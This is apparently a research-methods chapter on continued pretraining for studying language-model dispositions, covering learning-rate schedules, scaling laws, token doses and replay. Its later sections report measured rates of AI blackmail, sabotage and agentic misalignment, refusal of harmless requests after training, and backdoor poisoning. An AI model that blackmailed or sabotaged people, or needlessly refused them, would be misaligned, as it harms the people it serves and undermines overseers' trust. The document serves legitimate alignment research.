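Before intervening, the researcher should resume training on the original data and compare the result with the next released checkpoint. For Pythia at step 71,000, the next checkpoint is at step 72,000, so the test takes 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of the compute of the full run. That is more than a 100-step intervention needs, but it is worth spending to avoid a misleading result.

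Repeating a training run is unlikely to reproduce the published weights exactly. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to repeat Pythia's early training from the published initial weights, using the original software. For the 70-million-parameter model, the distance between the reproduced and published weights was 0.06 after 8 steps, 3.9 after 128 and 113 after 1,000. In tests on a larger model, the type of GPU and version of PyTorch made almost no difference. The number of portions each batch was split into mattered more, probably because adding gradients in a different order changes the rounding. Going from 8 portions to 32 increased the distance from about 2.4 to 3.8.

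These distances need a comparison, because a researcher could have the data order wrong and not notice from the weights. When the 70-million-parameter model trained on the wrong version of the dataset, the one with duplicates, the distance after 1,000 steps was 122, only 7% more than with the right version. In another test over 128 steps, shuffling the sequences differently changed the distance from 3.89 to 3.93.

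Training loss is a better check on data order. Some batches are harder to predict than others, so the loss rises and falls from step to step. With the right data in the right order, these changes should match the developer's published training log almost from the start. EleutherAI and Ai2 both publish such logs. A different order may give the same average loss, but not the same pattern. If the pattern matches but the average is slightly too high for the first few dozen steps, the optimizer state is a likely cause. A gap that persists suggests the wrong learning rate or number format.

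At the next checkpoint, the researcher should compare the resumed run with the released checkpoint on held-out loss and the planned behavioural test. Repeating the resumed run, say three times, shows how much difference to accept. If everything has been restored, the released checkpoint is effectively a fourth rerun, and its scores should differ from the others by about as much as they differ from one another. By chance, it will be the furthest from the rest a quarter of the time, so a slightly larger difference doesn't mean the restoration failed. The comparison should use all the test items, because selecting those the released checkpoint got right would favour it, as the 10- to 22-point drops in Nadkarni's reruns suggest.

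A test can also fail because the release itself is faulty. The same blog post reports that several published sets of checkpoints for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia were corrupt, including one in which every step contained the same weights. EleutherAI was fixing the files when the post appeared. The post also gives evidence, which it calls convincing but not conclusive, that the "deduplicated" model of that size was trained on the standard data. A researcher can check in minutes that consecutive checkpoints differ. Detecting a mislabeled dataset takes longer, but a short run on each candidate version, compared with the published log, should show which one the developer used.

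## Setting the learning rate

A run that branches from an intermediate checkpoint can continue the original learning-rate schedule, but a finished base model has already reached the end of its schedule. By then the rate has usually fallen to a tenth of its peak or less, so new documents change the weights only slightly. Raising the rate again (rewarming) lets the model learn faster but disturbs what it has already learned, so the researcher has to decide how much disturbance to accept.

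### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Many base models, including OLMo 2, have a cosine schedule. After a linear warmup to the peak rate η_max, the rate falls along half a cosine wave to η_min at the last planned step, T. The developer has to fix T in advance, since it affects the rate at every step. A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this. After the same warmup, the rate stays at η_max until step D and then decays quickly, for example exponentially:

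η(t) = η_max · (η_min/η_max)^((t − D)/(T − D)).

The learning rate decay can begin at any time. The learning rate is still high at a checkpoint saved just before the decay begins, so another researcher can continue training from it without rewarming.

### Rewarming compared with retraining

In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) started with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile corpus. They continued pretraining it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer corpus from similar sources, without replaying any of the Pile. In three separate runs, they raised the learning rate to a peak of 0.00015, 0.0003 (the original peak) or 0.0006, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that peak. A higher peak gave a lower final loss on SlimPajama and a higher one on the Pile. All three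 models ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on that corpus alone.

However, rewarming took a long time to help. For the first 100 billion tokens, a copy trained at a constant rate without rewarming had the lowest loss on SlimPajama. A run of 1 billion tokens ends long before that point.

The from-scratch model in that study never trained on the Pile, so it can't show what training on both corpora from the start would have achieved. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They also moved the smaller model from the Pile to 200 billion tokens of German web text. For the second corpus, the learning rate returned to its original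 peak of 0.0003 and decayed to 0.00003, and some runs replaced part of the new data with replay from the Pile. The from-scratch models trained on a mix of both corpora, totaling 600 billion tokens with SlimPajama or 500 billion with German. The table gives the final loss.

| Model and new data | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6B, SlimPajama | Rewarmed, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
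| 9.6B, SlimPajama | Rewarmed, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 9.6B, SlimPajama | Both corpora from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 405M, SlimPajama | Rewarmed, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 405M, SlimPajama | Rewarmed, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 405M, SlimPajama | Both corpora from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405M, German | Rewarmed, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 405M, German | Rewarmed, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
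| 405M, German | Both corpora from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With replay, the average loss came within 0.02 of that from full retraining, and training used at most half the tokens. Models that returned to the peak learning rate and stayed there learned the new corpus less well, so decaying the rate mattered as well as raising it.

These figures also give a transfer ratio, R, if the new corpus counts as the intervention. Before the second stage, the 9.6-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.24 on SlimPajama. Retraining lowered it by 0.22 and the continued run with replay lowered it by 0.24, so R = 0.24/0.22 = 1.09. The changes on the Pile were small. From a starting loss of 1.75, retraining lowered the loss by 0.03 and the continued run raised it by 0.04.

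The benchmark averages were also close, at 47.7% for the continued 9.6-billion-parameter model with replay and 48.0% for the retrained one. But on MMLU the continued model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data caused this gap, though with one run per condition it could also be chance. Two models with nearly the same average loss can evidently differ a good deal on a particular test. Neither study measured dispositions, and text about AI conduct makes up so little of these corpora that a model's tendencies could change a lot without visibly changing the loss.

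### The loss spike from rewarming

Part of the damage to old knowledge comes from the higher learning rate itself rather than the new data. When Ibrahim and colleagues rewarmed a model and kept training it on the Pile, its Pile loss rose by about 0.1 at the original peak rate of 0.0003 and by 0.2 at 0.0006. The model was slow to recover. When the data changed to SlimPajama, the rises were 0.35 and 0.45, so rewarming alone could explain nearly a third of the increase at the original peak.

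Warmup length made no lasting difference. After 50 billion tokens, models that had warmed up for 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the planned steps had similar losses, although starting directly at the peak caused a brief spike. Warmup may matter more in a short run. One percent of the SlimPajama run was about 1,300 steps, while Tice and colleagues' entire continued stage was about 240. A spike that is negligible over 300 billion tokens could last for much of a run that short, so a gradual warmup is still a sensible precaution.

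Ibrahim and colleagues also tried schedules that need no rewarming. After the initial warmup, the learning rate falls to an intermediate level and stays there through every later dataset, with a short final decay whenever someone wants a finished model. On 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 405-million-parameter model reached about the same loss with these schedules as with a cosine schedule. It also forgot very little when trained on the same corpus in three successive portions. The researchers did not test these schedules with a change of corpus.

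### Why NVIDIA's results favoured no rewarming

Parmar and colleagues recommend the opposite for their 15-billion-parameter model. Its learning rate had fallen from 0.00045 to 0.000045 over the original 8 trillion tokens of training. They then continued training for 300 billion tokens, and the best schedule started at 0.000045 and decayed along a cosine to a hundredth of that value. This schedule reached an average accuracy of 55.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8% to 55.1% for three schedules with some warmup and 52.8% for their best warmup-stable-decay schedule.

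The evidence against warmup is weak. The gaps are less than one percentage point, and most or all of each comes from one multilingual mathematics benchmark, where the winning schedule scored about 3 points higher. On a test of writing Python code, two of the schedules with warmup beat it and the third tied with it. The evidence against the warmup-stable-decay schedule is stronger, because that schedule scored lower on all four benchmarks.

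The studies also tested different learning-rate schedules. The highest peak that Parmar and colleagues describe was 0.0000675, or 15% of the original peak, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues returned to their model's full original peak. Ibrahim and colleagues' low-rate run held the rate constant at 0.00003, while the NVIDIA model in Parmar and colleagues' study did best when the rate decayed from the final pretraining rate. Neither group compared that decay schedule with a full rewarming on the same model.

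Three differences in the set-ups probably explain the rest of the disagreement:

- **Data.** Apart from a small set of questions and answers, the NVIDIA run reused its pretraining sources, so the model had little to learn that required large changes to the weights. SlimPajama was a milder change than German, but it was still a new corpus.
- **Budget.** Both continued runs on English text had about 300 billion tokens. That doubled the training of the 9.6-billion-parameter model but added less than 4% to NVIDIA's. A short stage leaves less time to recover from a high rate.
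- **Starting model.** NVIDIA's model had trained on about 27 times as many tokens, so it had more to lose from the disturbance.

A typical study of dispositions has a similar starting model and relative budget to the NVIDIA run, but it adds unfamiliar text, as the other studies do. A low learning rate protects the model's abilities in such a study, but it may also make the documents' effect smaller than it would be at an ordinary pretraining rate.

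### Predicting loss from the schedule

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, give a formula for the loss at any step s of an ordinary pretraining run:

L(s) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂.

L₀ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and A, α and C are positive constants fitted to measured losses. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far,

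S₁ = Σ ηᵢ,

which roughly tracks how far the weights have moved. S₂ is the annealing term. It grows when the rate falls and shrinks when it rises:

S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · λ^(i−k), for i from 1 to s and k from 1 to i.

The factor λ, usually set to 0.999, represents a delay. When the rate changes, the loss keeps responding for about another thousand steps.

For a model of 594 million parameters with batches of 4 million tokens, the fitted law was

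L = 2.628 + 0.429 · S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 · S₂.

Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. It then predicted the loss under other schedules of 60,000 steps with an average error of about 0.2%. The table applies the formula to two schedules of 20,000 steps with a peak rate of 0.0002.

| Schedule | S₁ | S₂ | Loss from the S₁ term | Reduction from the S₂ term | Predicted loss |
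|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4.0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 2.828 |
| Constant for 16,000 steps, then straight down to zero | 3.6 | 0.151 | 0.212 | 0.062 | 2.778 |

The decay gives up some movement of the weights, which costs 0.012, but it gains 0.062 from annealing.

The same constants give a reasonable estimate of the rewarming spike. Raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0003 eventually lowers S₂ by 0.00027 × 1,000 = 0.27, which adds 0.411 × 0.27 = 0.11 to the loss. The measured rise on unchanged data was about 0.1, though that was for a different model and corpus.

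The law also gives an estimate of how long a rewarmed run must be to recover its starting loss. Suppose that the decayed model in the table trains on more of the same text for 240 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, while the rate rises to 0.0002 over 24 steps and then falls linearly to zero. Ignoring the delayed effect of the earlier decay, the predicted loss ends about 0.008 higher than it started, because the run stops before most of the benefit of its own decay appears. With the same shape of schedule, the loss would take roughly 5,500 steps, or 22 billion tokens, to return to its starting level. These figures extrapolate from a single fitted model and are reliable only to an order of magnitude. They suggest that a short rewarmed run slightly reduces general ability, by an amount proportional to the peak rate.

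### Laws that include a change of data

In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) extend this formula to training on a new corpus. With S₁ and S₂ for the original run and S₁′ and S₂′ for the continued one, the loss is

L = L₀ + A(S₁ + S₁′)^(−α) − C₁S₂ − C₂S₂′ + B(1 − (1 + E · S₁′)^(−β)).

The last term is the effect of the change in data. It starts at zero and approaches B, which is positive for loss on the old corpus and negative for loss on the new one. The constants are fitted separately for each corpus.

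Wang and colleagues interpret the continued run as a transition between two curves. One is the loss of a model that keeps training on the old corpus, which is what a sham run measures. The other is the loss of a model trained from scratch on the new corpus with the same schedule. If B is the full distance between them, the transfer ratio for loss is

R = 1 − (1 + E · S₁′)^(−β),

so R rises towards 1 as the continued run gets longer or its rate gets higher. This is the most direct connection between the learning rate and the quality of the substitution, although it applies to average loss after a complete change of corpus.

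In one of their fits, E was about 99. A 240-step run with a peak learning rate of 0.000225 and an average of about half that has S₁′ = 0.027. Cutting the peak to a fifth reduces S₁′ to 0.0054, but the predicted shift becomes only two to three times smaller for any β between 0 and 1. Lowering the learning rate may therefore weaken an effect less than the size of the cut suggests.

The law makes several other predictions, which Wang and colleagues checked on models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters:

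- A higher peak rate lowers the final loss on the new corpus and raises it on the old one.
- A model whose rate has not fully decayed adapts better to new data than a fully decayed one, with or without rewarming. They therefore recommend that developers also release a version from before the final decay.
- The loss on the old corpus can return to its starting level if the original training was short or the two corpora are similar. Otherwise it never will, however long the continued run lasts.

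Gupta and colleagues gained nothing by starting from earlier Pythia checkpoints, but those checkpoints had also trained on less text, so their result does not contradict the finding about undecayed models.

For released models with undisclosed training, Wang and colleagues fit S₁ as another unknown, assume that the original learning rate ended at zero, and use a public web corpus in place of the original data. With these changes, the law predicted the later losses of Llama 3.2 1B from the early part of a run on legal text.

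Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, predict the best learning rate and batch size instead of the loss curve. They first train small models on the new data to learn how loss falls with compute C:

L(C) = L₀ + αC^(−γ).

They then measure the checkpoint's loss on the new data, L_init, and work out how much compute a from-scratch model would need to reach it:

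C_pre = (α / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ).

The method adds the planned run's compute to the compute estimated for the checkpoint, then uses a second fitted relation to set the learning rate and batch size from the total. As the total grows, the best learning rate falls and the best batch size rises. A checkpoint that already predicts the new data well has a higher compute estimate, so it gets a lower learning rate.

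The method was tested on a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on 6 trillion tokens and was then trained on 55 billion more. The predicted learning rate of 0.00005 gave an average benchmark score of 51.3, compared with 51.0 at 0.00003 and 47.6 at 0.0005. A rate ten times the predicted one was clearly harmful, but the test can't confirm the exact prediction. Using the raw number of pretraining tokens instead of C_pre gave a rate of 0.00002, a larger batch and a score of 51.1, so C_pre, the method's central idea, made little measurable difference.

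The learning rate should also take batch size into account. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of how to mix old and new data, found that a rate of 0.00001 worked best in a pilot with small batches. After further tuning for the full-sized runs, it used a peak of 0.00012, twelve times as high. Copying a learning rate from another study without also matching its batch size can therefore be a serious mistake.

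### Choosing a schedule by goal

These laws don't predict dispositions, and the experiments behind them don't show which learning rate best reproduces the effect that training from scratch would have on a disposition. The schedule should therefore match the stage of training that the run is meant to imitate. If there is no such stage, a researcher can try two or three peak learning rates on ordinary text and use the highest one that doesn't lower general scores. Choosing the peak that gives the largest effect on the disposition would bias the result upwards.

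| Goal | Starting checkpoint | Learning rate | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate an ordinary stretch of pretraining | An intermediate checkpoint | The original rate at that step, then the original schedule | If the tests need a finished model, decay the treated and sham runs in the same way before measuring |
| Imitate midtraining | The last checkpoint before midtraining | The developer's own midtraining peak and decay | If only the finished model is available, rewarm to the midtraining peak and report the extra cycle |
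| Implant content cheaply | The finished base model | Start at the final rate, or at about a tenth of the original peak if the final rate was zero, and decay to near zero | Check that the model has learned the documents before interpreting a null result |

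## Setting the number of tokens and the data mixture

Even with a suitable learning rate, a continued run with too few altered documents may not change a disposition. Published token counts are a poor guide to how many are enough. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a large effect from 3 to 5 million tokens, while OpenAI's 340 million made no significant difference on agentic tasks. For models with at least 12 billion parameters and a test that closely resembles the documents, 20 to 200 million tokens is a reasonable starting range. Changing the result on a harder test may take far more tokens, or may not be possible with any number.

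### Four quantities in one dose

Suppose that a study reports a dose of 200 million tokens. That could mean the distinct tokens of target content (the documents that carry the intervention), the target tokens the model trains on after several passes, or the length of the whole run including replay. If U is the number of distinct target tokens, k the number of passes over them and s their share of each batch, the model trains on U × k target tokens, and the whole run has

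N = U × k / s tokens.

The largest experiment by Baines and colleagues with both treated and control models used 47.5 million unique tokens (U), repeated for four epochs (k), as half of the training mixture (s). They report the dose as 190 million tokens, which is U × k, but the whole run had 380 million. This section also reports doses as U × k wherever a study gives enough detail.

Two runs with the same U × k can change the weights by very different amounts. Baines and colleagues trained on 380 million tokens in small batches, which took about 1,450 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00001. The continued run of Tice and colleagues, with 500 million target tokens, took about 240 steps, but its peak learning rate was more than twenty times as high. The sum of the learning rates over all steps, which roughly tracks how far the weights move, was about 0.008 for the Baines run and 0.027 for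 the Tice run.

The share s may matter less than the number of target tokens, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples largely determined whether a backdoor worked. The effect of repetition is less certain. Two passes over ordinary text can be nearly as good as one pass over twice as much fresh text, but repeating a narrow set of synthetic documents could teach the model their wording rather than the general pattern. None of the studies in this section held U × k constant while varying k, so they can't show which happens.

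### Dose curves on a fictional task

The most detailed dose curves come from Baines and colleagues' fictional trading world, where a model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to voyages. The clerk can either choose the crew with the lowest total price or follow a charter that never mentions price. Under the charter, the clerk first excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week, then ranks the rest by criteria such as how few voyages they have made that year.

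After continued pretraining on documents about one of the rules, each model trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction data. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same crew. The test consisted of 3,000 decisions for which the rules gave different answers. Control models trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them replay text, and then went through the same later stages.

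The table shows what percentage of the time each model chose the charter's crew. The result for the model trained on charter documents comes before the result for its control.

| Charter tokens | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 / 12 | 18 / 21 | | |
| 5 million | 11 / 10 | 39 / 29 | 48 / 40 | |
| 19 million | | 49 / 18 | 46 / 32 | 84 / 53 (20 million, earlier recipe) |
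| 50 million | 12 / 9 | 65 / 22 | 62 / 26 | |
| 190 million | | | 75 / 43 | 90 / 37 |
| 1 billion | | | | 89 / no control |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, training on 1 million tokens had no effect, but the charter rate rose with each increase beyond that. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, the rate reached 90% with 190 million tokens, and using five times as many did not raise it further.

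The controls also show how much these figures vary by chance. With 27 billion parameters, the four controls ranged from 26% to 43%, with no clear relation to the amount of replay text. The 8-point difference at 5 million tokens is therefore too small to count as an effect. Measured against the controls' average of 35%, the differences were 13, 11, 27 and 40 points, which form a more regular curve than those from the matched pairs.

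No dose changed the smallest model's choices. The model could learn the charter, since it chose the charter's crew 95% of the time after fine-tuning on examples of that choice. The 50 million tokens may also have had some effect, because when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, this model followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. A null result from a small model is therefore weak evidence about both larger models and the documents themselves.

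Documents about profit also worked. After training on 190 million tokens of them, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, compared with 55% for the control. The 12-billion-parameter controls already chose the cheapest crew in about 70% of cases, and training on 50 million tokens raised this only to 81%.

### What a few conflicting examples undo

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with examples in which the clerk followed the opposite rule. GLM-4.5-Air's charter rate fell from 90% to 13%.

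The reported size of this conflicting set is 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in a third. The set has 164 examples of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so it must contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which rules out the lowest figure. The other two can both be right if 80,000 counts a single pass, at about 490 tokens per example, and 180,000 counts both training passes. The loss was computed only on the assistant's replies, which made up about 2% of each example, so the conflicting set contributed fewer than 2,000 tokens to the loss per pass.

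Comparing 80,000 tokens with 190 million makes the documents look weaker than they were. The 164 examples were the only fine-tuning examples that favoured either rule, because the other 8,028 fit both equally well. The 164 also lowered the control's charter rate sharply, from 37% to 5%. The effect of the documents shrank from 53 percentage points to 8, but in log-odds it fell from 2.7 to 1.0, so more than a third of it remained on that scale.

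The reverse case was less one-sided than the paper's description. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% against 38%). Its control chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time.

Training on more documents gave little protection against the conflicting examples. When fine-tuning included them, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 15% of the time after 20 million tokens, 13% after 190 million and 17% after 1 billion. Asking the models about the charter did not reveal the problem, because those fine-tuned with and without the conflicting examples knew and endorsed it about equally. A researcher who chooses the number of tokens by asking a model about its values could settle on a number that doesn't control its behaviour.

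### Descriptions and demonstrations

The content of the documents can matter as much as their number. About half of Baines and colleagues' documents worked through a specific case in which a clerk applied the rule, while the rest only described the practice. When they replaced the worked cases with more description, still using 50 million tokens of documents, the 12-billion-parameter model's charter rate was 37% instead of 65%. The control's rate was 22%, so about two-thirds of the effect depended on the worked cases.

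A related experiment tested whether documents can teach rules that never appear in fine-tuning. The documents included all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five, and this time they always followed the charter. On cases decided by the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after 190 million tokens, compared with 19% for its control. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gained less, scoring 37% against its control's 26%. Removing demonstrations of those two rules from the documents reduced the gains "by a factor of" 0.73 and 0.35, which could mean either the share lost or the share that remained.

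Baines and colleagues repeated this kind of test with "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language. The fine-tuning examples showed four of its unusual rules and left out four others. The table gives the share of cases in which GLM-4.5-Air used the four omitted rules.

| Python 4 tokens | Before the examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million (10 million, four passes) | 41% | 11% |
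| 200 million (49.5 million, four passes) | 75% | 50% |

Training on more tokens produced a stronger effect that also lasted better through fine-tuning. Testing only before fine-tuning would have understated the benefit of the extra tokens. The larger token counts also included more distinct documents, so the gain could come from greater variety as well as more training.

### Doses in tests of agentic misconduct

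*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), studies behavior such as blackmail and sabotage rather than rules for shipping clerks. It is the source of the 41-million-token result mentioned earlier, which combined documents about a model specification with fine-tuning on aligned examples. For Qwen2.5 32B, the paper reports an agentic misalignment rate of 68% for the original assistant, 48% after fine-tuning alone and 5% with both stages. For Qwen3 32B, the rates are 54%, 14% and 7%, so the documents added much less when fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the misalignment.

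Baines and colleagues tested the released models and obtained similar rates, except that the documents' contribution for Qwen3 fell to about 3 points. When they then reversed 2% of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. With 20% reversed, the rate returned to the original assistant's level. Li and colleagues had found that the rate rose much less as more examples were reversed, but theirs started at about 50% with none reversed, which left it little room to rise. The same paper elsewhere reports 5% for that condition.

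Li and colleagues also claim that documents change what a model learns from later examples. In one experiment, the documents tie a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the fine-tuning examples show only the liking for cream cheese. The question is whether the model then favours affordable or American things in general. This could happen because the documents promote that value directly. To separate the two explanations, Baines and colleagues compared four models and calculated

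I = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is the strength of the trait. I is positive only if the documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two traits, I ranged from −0.04 to +0.20 and was distinguishable from zero in seven of twelve cases, one of them marginal. The models with the largest effects for one trait showed none for the other. A study that omits the "documents only" model can't tell whether its documents shaped the later learning or just added to it.

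Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used more tokens in alignment work at Anthropic, described in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how it should think and behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems, then gave the models a short round of general chat training. As little as 14 million tokens of stories reduced misconduct. With more than 300 million tokens of mixed documents, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. With a large set that put more emphasis on stories, the rate fell to 19%. The smaller sets were not random subsets of the larger ones, so differences in content could explain part of the trend.

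Some of their chat data was far more efficient than these figures suggest. Training on about 85 million tokens of conversations that closely resembled the tests reduced misalignment from 22% to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma did the same. When they didn't rewrite the answers in the advice data to fit the constitution better, the last step in preparing it, the rate was 19%. That step mattered more than the 28-fold difference in tokens. These results come from fine-tuning on conversations, so the token counts don't carry over to plain documents.

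Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but in most other studies the benefit of such documents weakened. This may be because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted. In the shipping task, by contrast, a model got the same reward whether it followed the charter or looked for the lowest price.

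Training on more tokens doesn't always give better results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studies documents meant to protect a model from becoming misaligned in later training. It compares nine copies of Nemotron 3 Super, each trained on a different number of tokens, from 10 million to 1.8 billion. The smallest amount had little effect, and every amount from 100 million up kept misalignment well below the baseline. The misalignment rate was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26% on tests similar to the later training and 19% on less similar ones. It was higher at some of the larger amounts, though chance may account for part of the rise because only one model was trained at each amount.

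### A very small dose with low-rank updates

The smallest dose in this group comes from *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. It gives their length as 3 million tokens in one place and 5.1 million in another. Instead of changing each weight matrix W freely, it trained a low-rank update,

W′ = W + c · B · A,

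where c is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training 1.6% as many numbers. The peak learning rate was 0.0002, twenty times the rate in the shipping experiments, so equal token counts don't imply equal amounts of training.

On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77%, and one trained on questions and answers about the same subject scored 40%. This comparison favours the documents, because the second model's loss counted only the replies, which contained 0.19 million tokens. The second model also started from the released assistant rather than the base model. In a comparison closer to a sham run, a model trained on animal documents scored 56%, and one trained on documents about urban density, produced in the same way, scored 45%.

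After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction data, the first two models scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. Most of the document-trained model's decline had happened by 2,500 examples, and the gap then closed because the other model improved.

### Why there is no single threshold

The table collects the main results. "Without" is the closest comparison in each study, which is not always a sham run.

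| Study and model | Target tokens | Measure | Without | With | Training between documents and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | Charter choices | 22% | 65% | Instruction data, ambiguous examples |
| Same, descriptions only | 50 million | Charter choices | 22% | 37% | Same |
| Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | Charter choices | 37% | 90% | Same |
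| Same | 190 million | Charter choices | 5% | 13% | Same, with 2% conflicting examples |
| Same | 190 million | Rules absent from fine-tuning | 19% | 53% | Instruction data, examples of the other rules |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B | 41 million | Agentic misalignment | 48% | 5% | Aligned examples |
| Kutasov and colleagues, Claude base model | Over 300 million | Blackmail | Over 60% | 25% | General chat data |
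| *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 to 5 million | Animal-welfare test | 40% (questions and answers) | 77% | None |
| Same | 3 to 5 million | Animal-welfare test | 52% (questions and answers) | 52% | 5,000 instruction examples |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9B | 500 million | Two-option questions | 35% | 15% | Full post-training |
| OpenAI, about the size of o4-mini | 340 million | Agentic tests | No significant difference | | Reasoning post-training |

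Much of the variation comes from how closely the test resembles the documents. Training GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens added 53 points on rules that also appeared in fine-tuning and 34 on rules that didn't. Tice and colleagues' documents changed answers to two-option questions about scenarios like those in the documents, both in their own study and in OpenAI's, but didn't change average behaviour in OpenAI's agentic tests.

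The timing of the measurement matters just as much. The animal documents gave a lead of 36 points immediately after training, but none after 5,000 unrelated examples. An experimenter who measured only immediately after training would conclude that 3 million tokens is plenty.

The other large factor is whether the documents demonstrate the behaviour or only describe it. At 50 million tokens, this made a difference of 28 points in the 12-billion-parameter model, more than the gain from raising the token count from 5 million to 50 million.

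The studies also differ in starting rate, model size and learning rate, so fitting one dose curve through the table would be meaningless. Dose comparisons are useful only within a study, where nothing else changes.

### Replay

Replay, which means mixing ordinary text into the new documents, limits how much of the model's earlier learning a continued run overwrites. When a model trains only on new documents, the loss doesn't penalise it for getting worse at other text, and replay restores that penalty. Replay also keeps the model from learning that every document is about AI, which could make the effects of the new documents spread to unrelated prompts.

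The right amount of replay depends on how different the new text is and how long the run lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 5% replay prevented most of the forgetting when moving between two English corpora, and they used 25% when moving from English to German. Studies of dispositions tend to use more. Baines and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both mixed target documents and replay in equal parts.

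OpenAI trained its models without replay, and they still matched the control on science and programming questions, so a short run doesn't have to obviously damage general ability. But OpenAI did not train a version with replay, so we can't tell from its results whether omitting replay affected how well the documents worked.

An equal mix of target and replay data is a sensible default for a run of this length. It doubles the compute per target token, but the added compute is small when the run is a thousandth of the length of pretraining. No study in this section compared replay ratios for training a disposition, so any claim that depends on the exact ratio must be tested separately.

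Replay doesn't prevent every side effect. After training on 190 million target tokens and as many replay tokens, Baines and colleagues' GLM-4.5-Air models scored nearly the same on MMLU but refused more harmless requests. Their choices between pairs of options were also less consistent and depended more on the order of the options. That could distort a misalignment test with two options, so the sham run should use replay data in place of the target documents.

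### Doubling the dose until the effect levels off

A researcher can find a suitable dose with a series of runs that differ only in the amount of target content:

1. Write enough documents for the highest dose. Make each smaller set a subset of the next, with every topic present even in the smallest, as Baines and colleagues did.
2. Give every run the same length, for example 400 million tokens. Use 12.5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 million target tokens, and fill the rest with replay.
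3. Train three seeds at each dose and three sham runs, then put all the models through the same later training.
4. Plot the effect against the logarithm of the dose, in both points and log-odds. If it is still rising at 200 million tokens, lengthen the runs and continue.
5. Repeat one dose with a different share of target content and another with fewer distinct documents and more passes.

Because the length is constant, all doses use the same learning-rate schedule and the same set of sham runs. The drawback is that the proportion of target content rises with the dose, from 3% to 50%, so the last step checks the proportion separately.

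For Nemotron 3 Super, these 18 runs would take about 2% of the compute for one full run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Post-training can take much more. A supervised stage of 4 billion tokens, like that of Tice and colleagues, is ten times as long as each continued run. Baines and colleagues' 100 million tokens of instruction data would add only a quarter to the length of each run, so they are more practical for a series this size. The researcher can then apply the full post-training only to the run with the chosen dose and the sham run.

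Testing several checkpoints from one long run takes even less compute, but it is less reliable because the learning rate has not yet decayed at the earlier checkpoints. The checkpoints also have to be close together. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 8.4 billion tokens in midtraining, or about every 84 million synthetic tokens. The base models typically reached their final misalignment rates early, so most of the change could have happened between two measurements.

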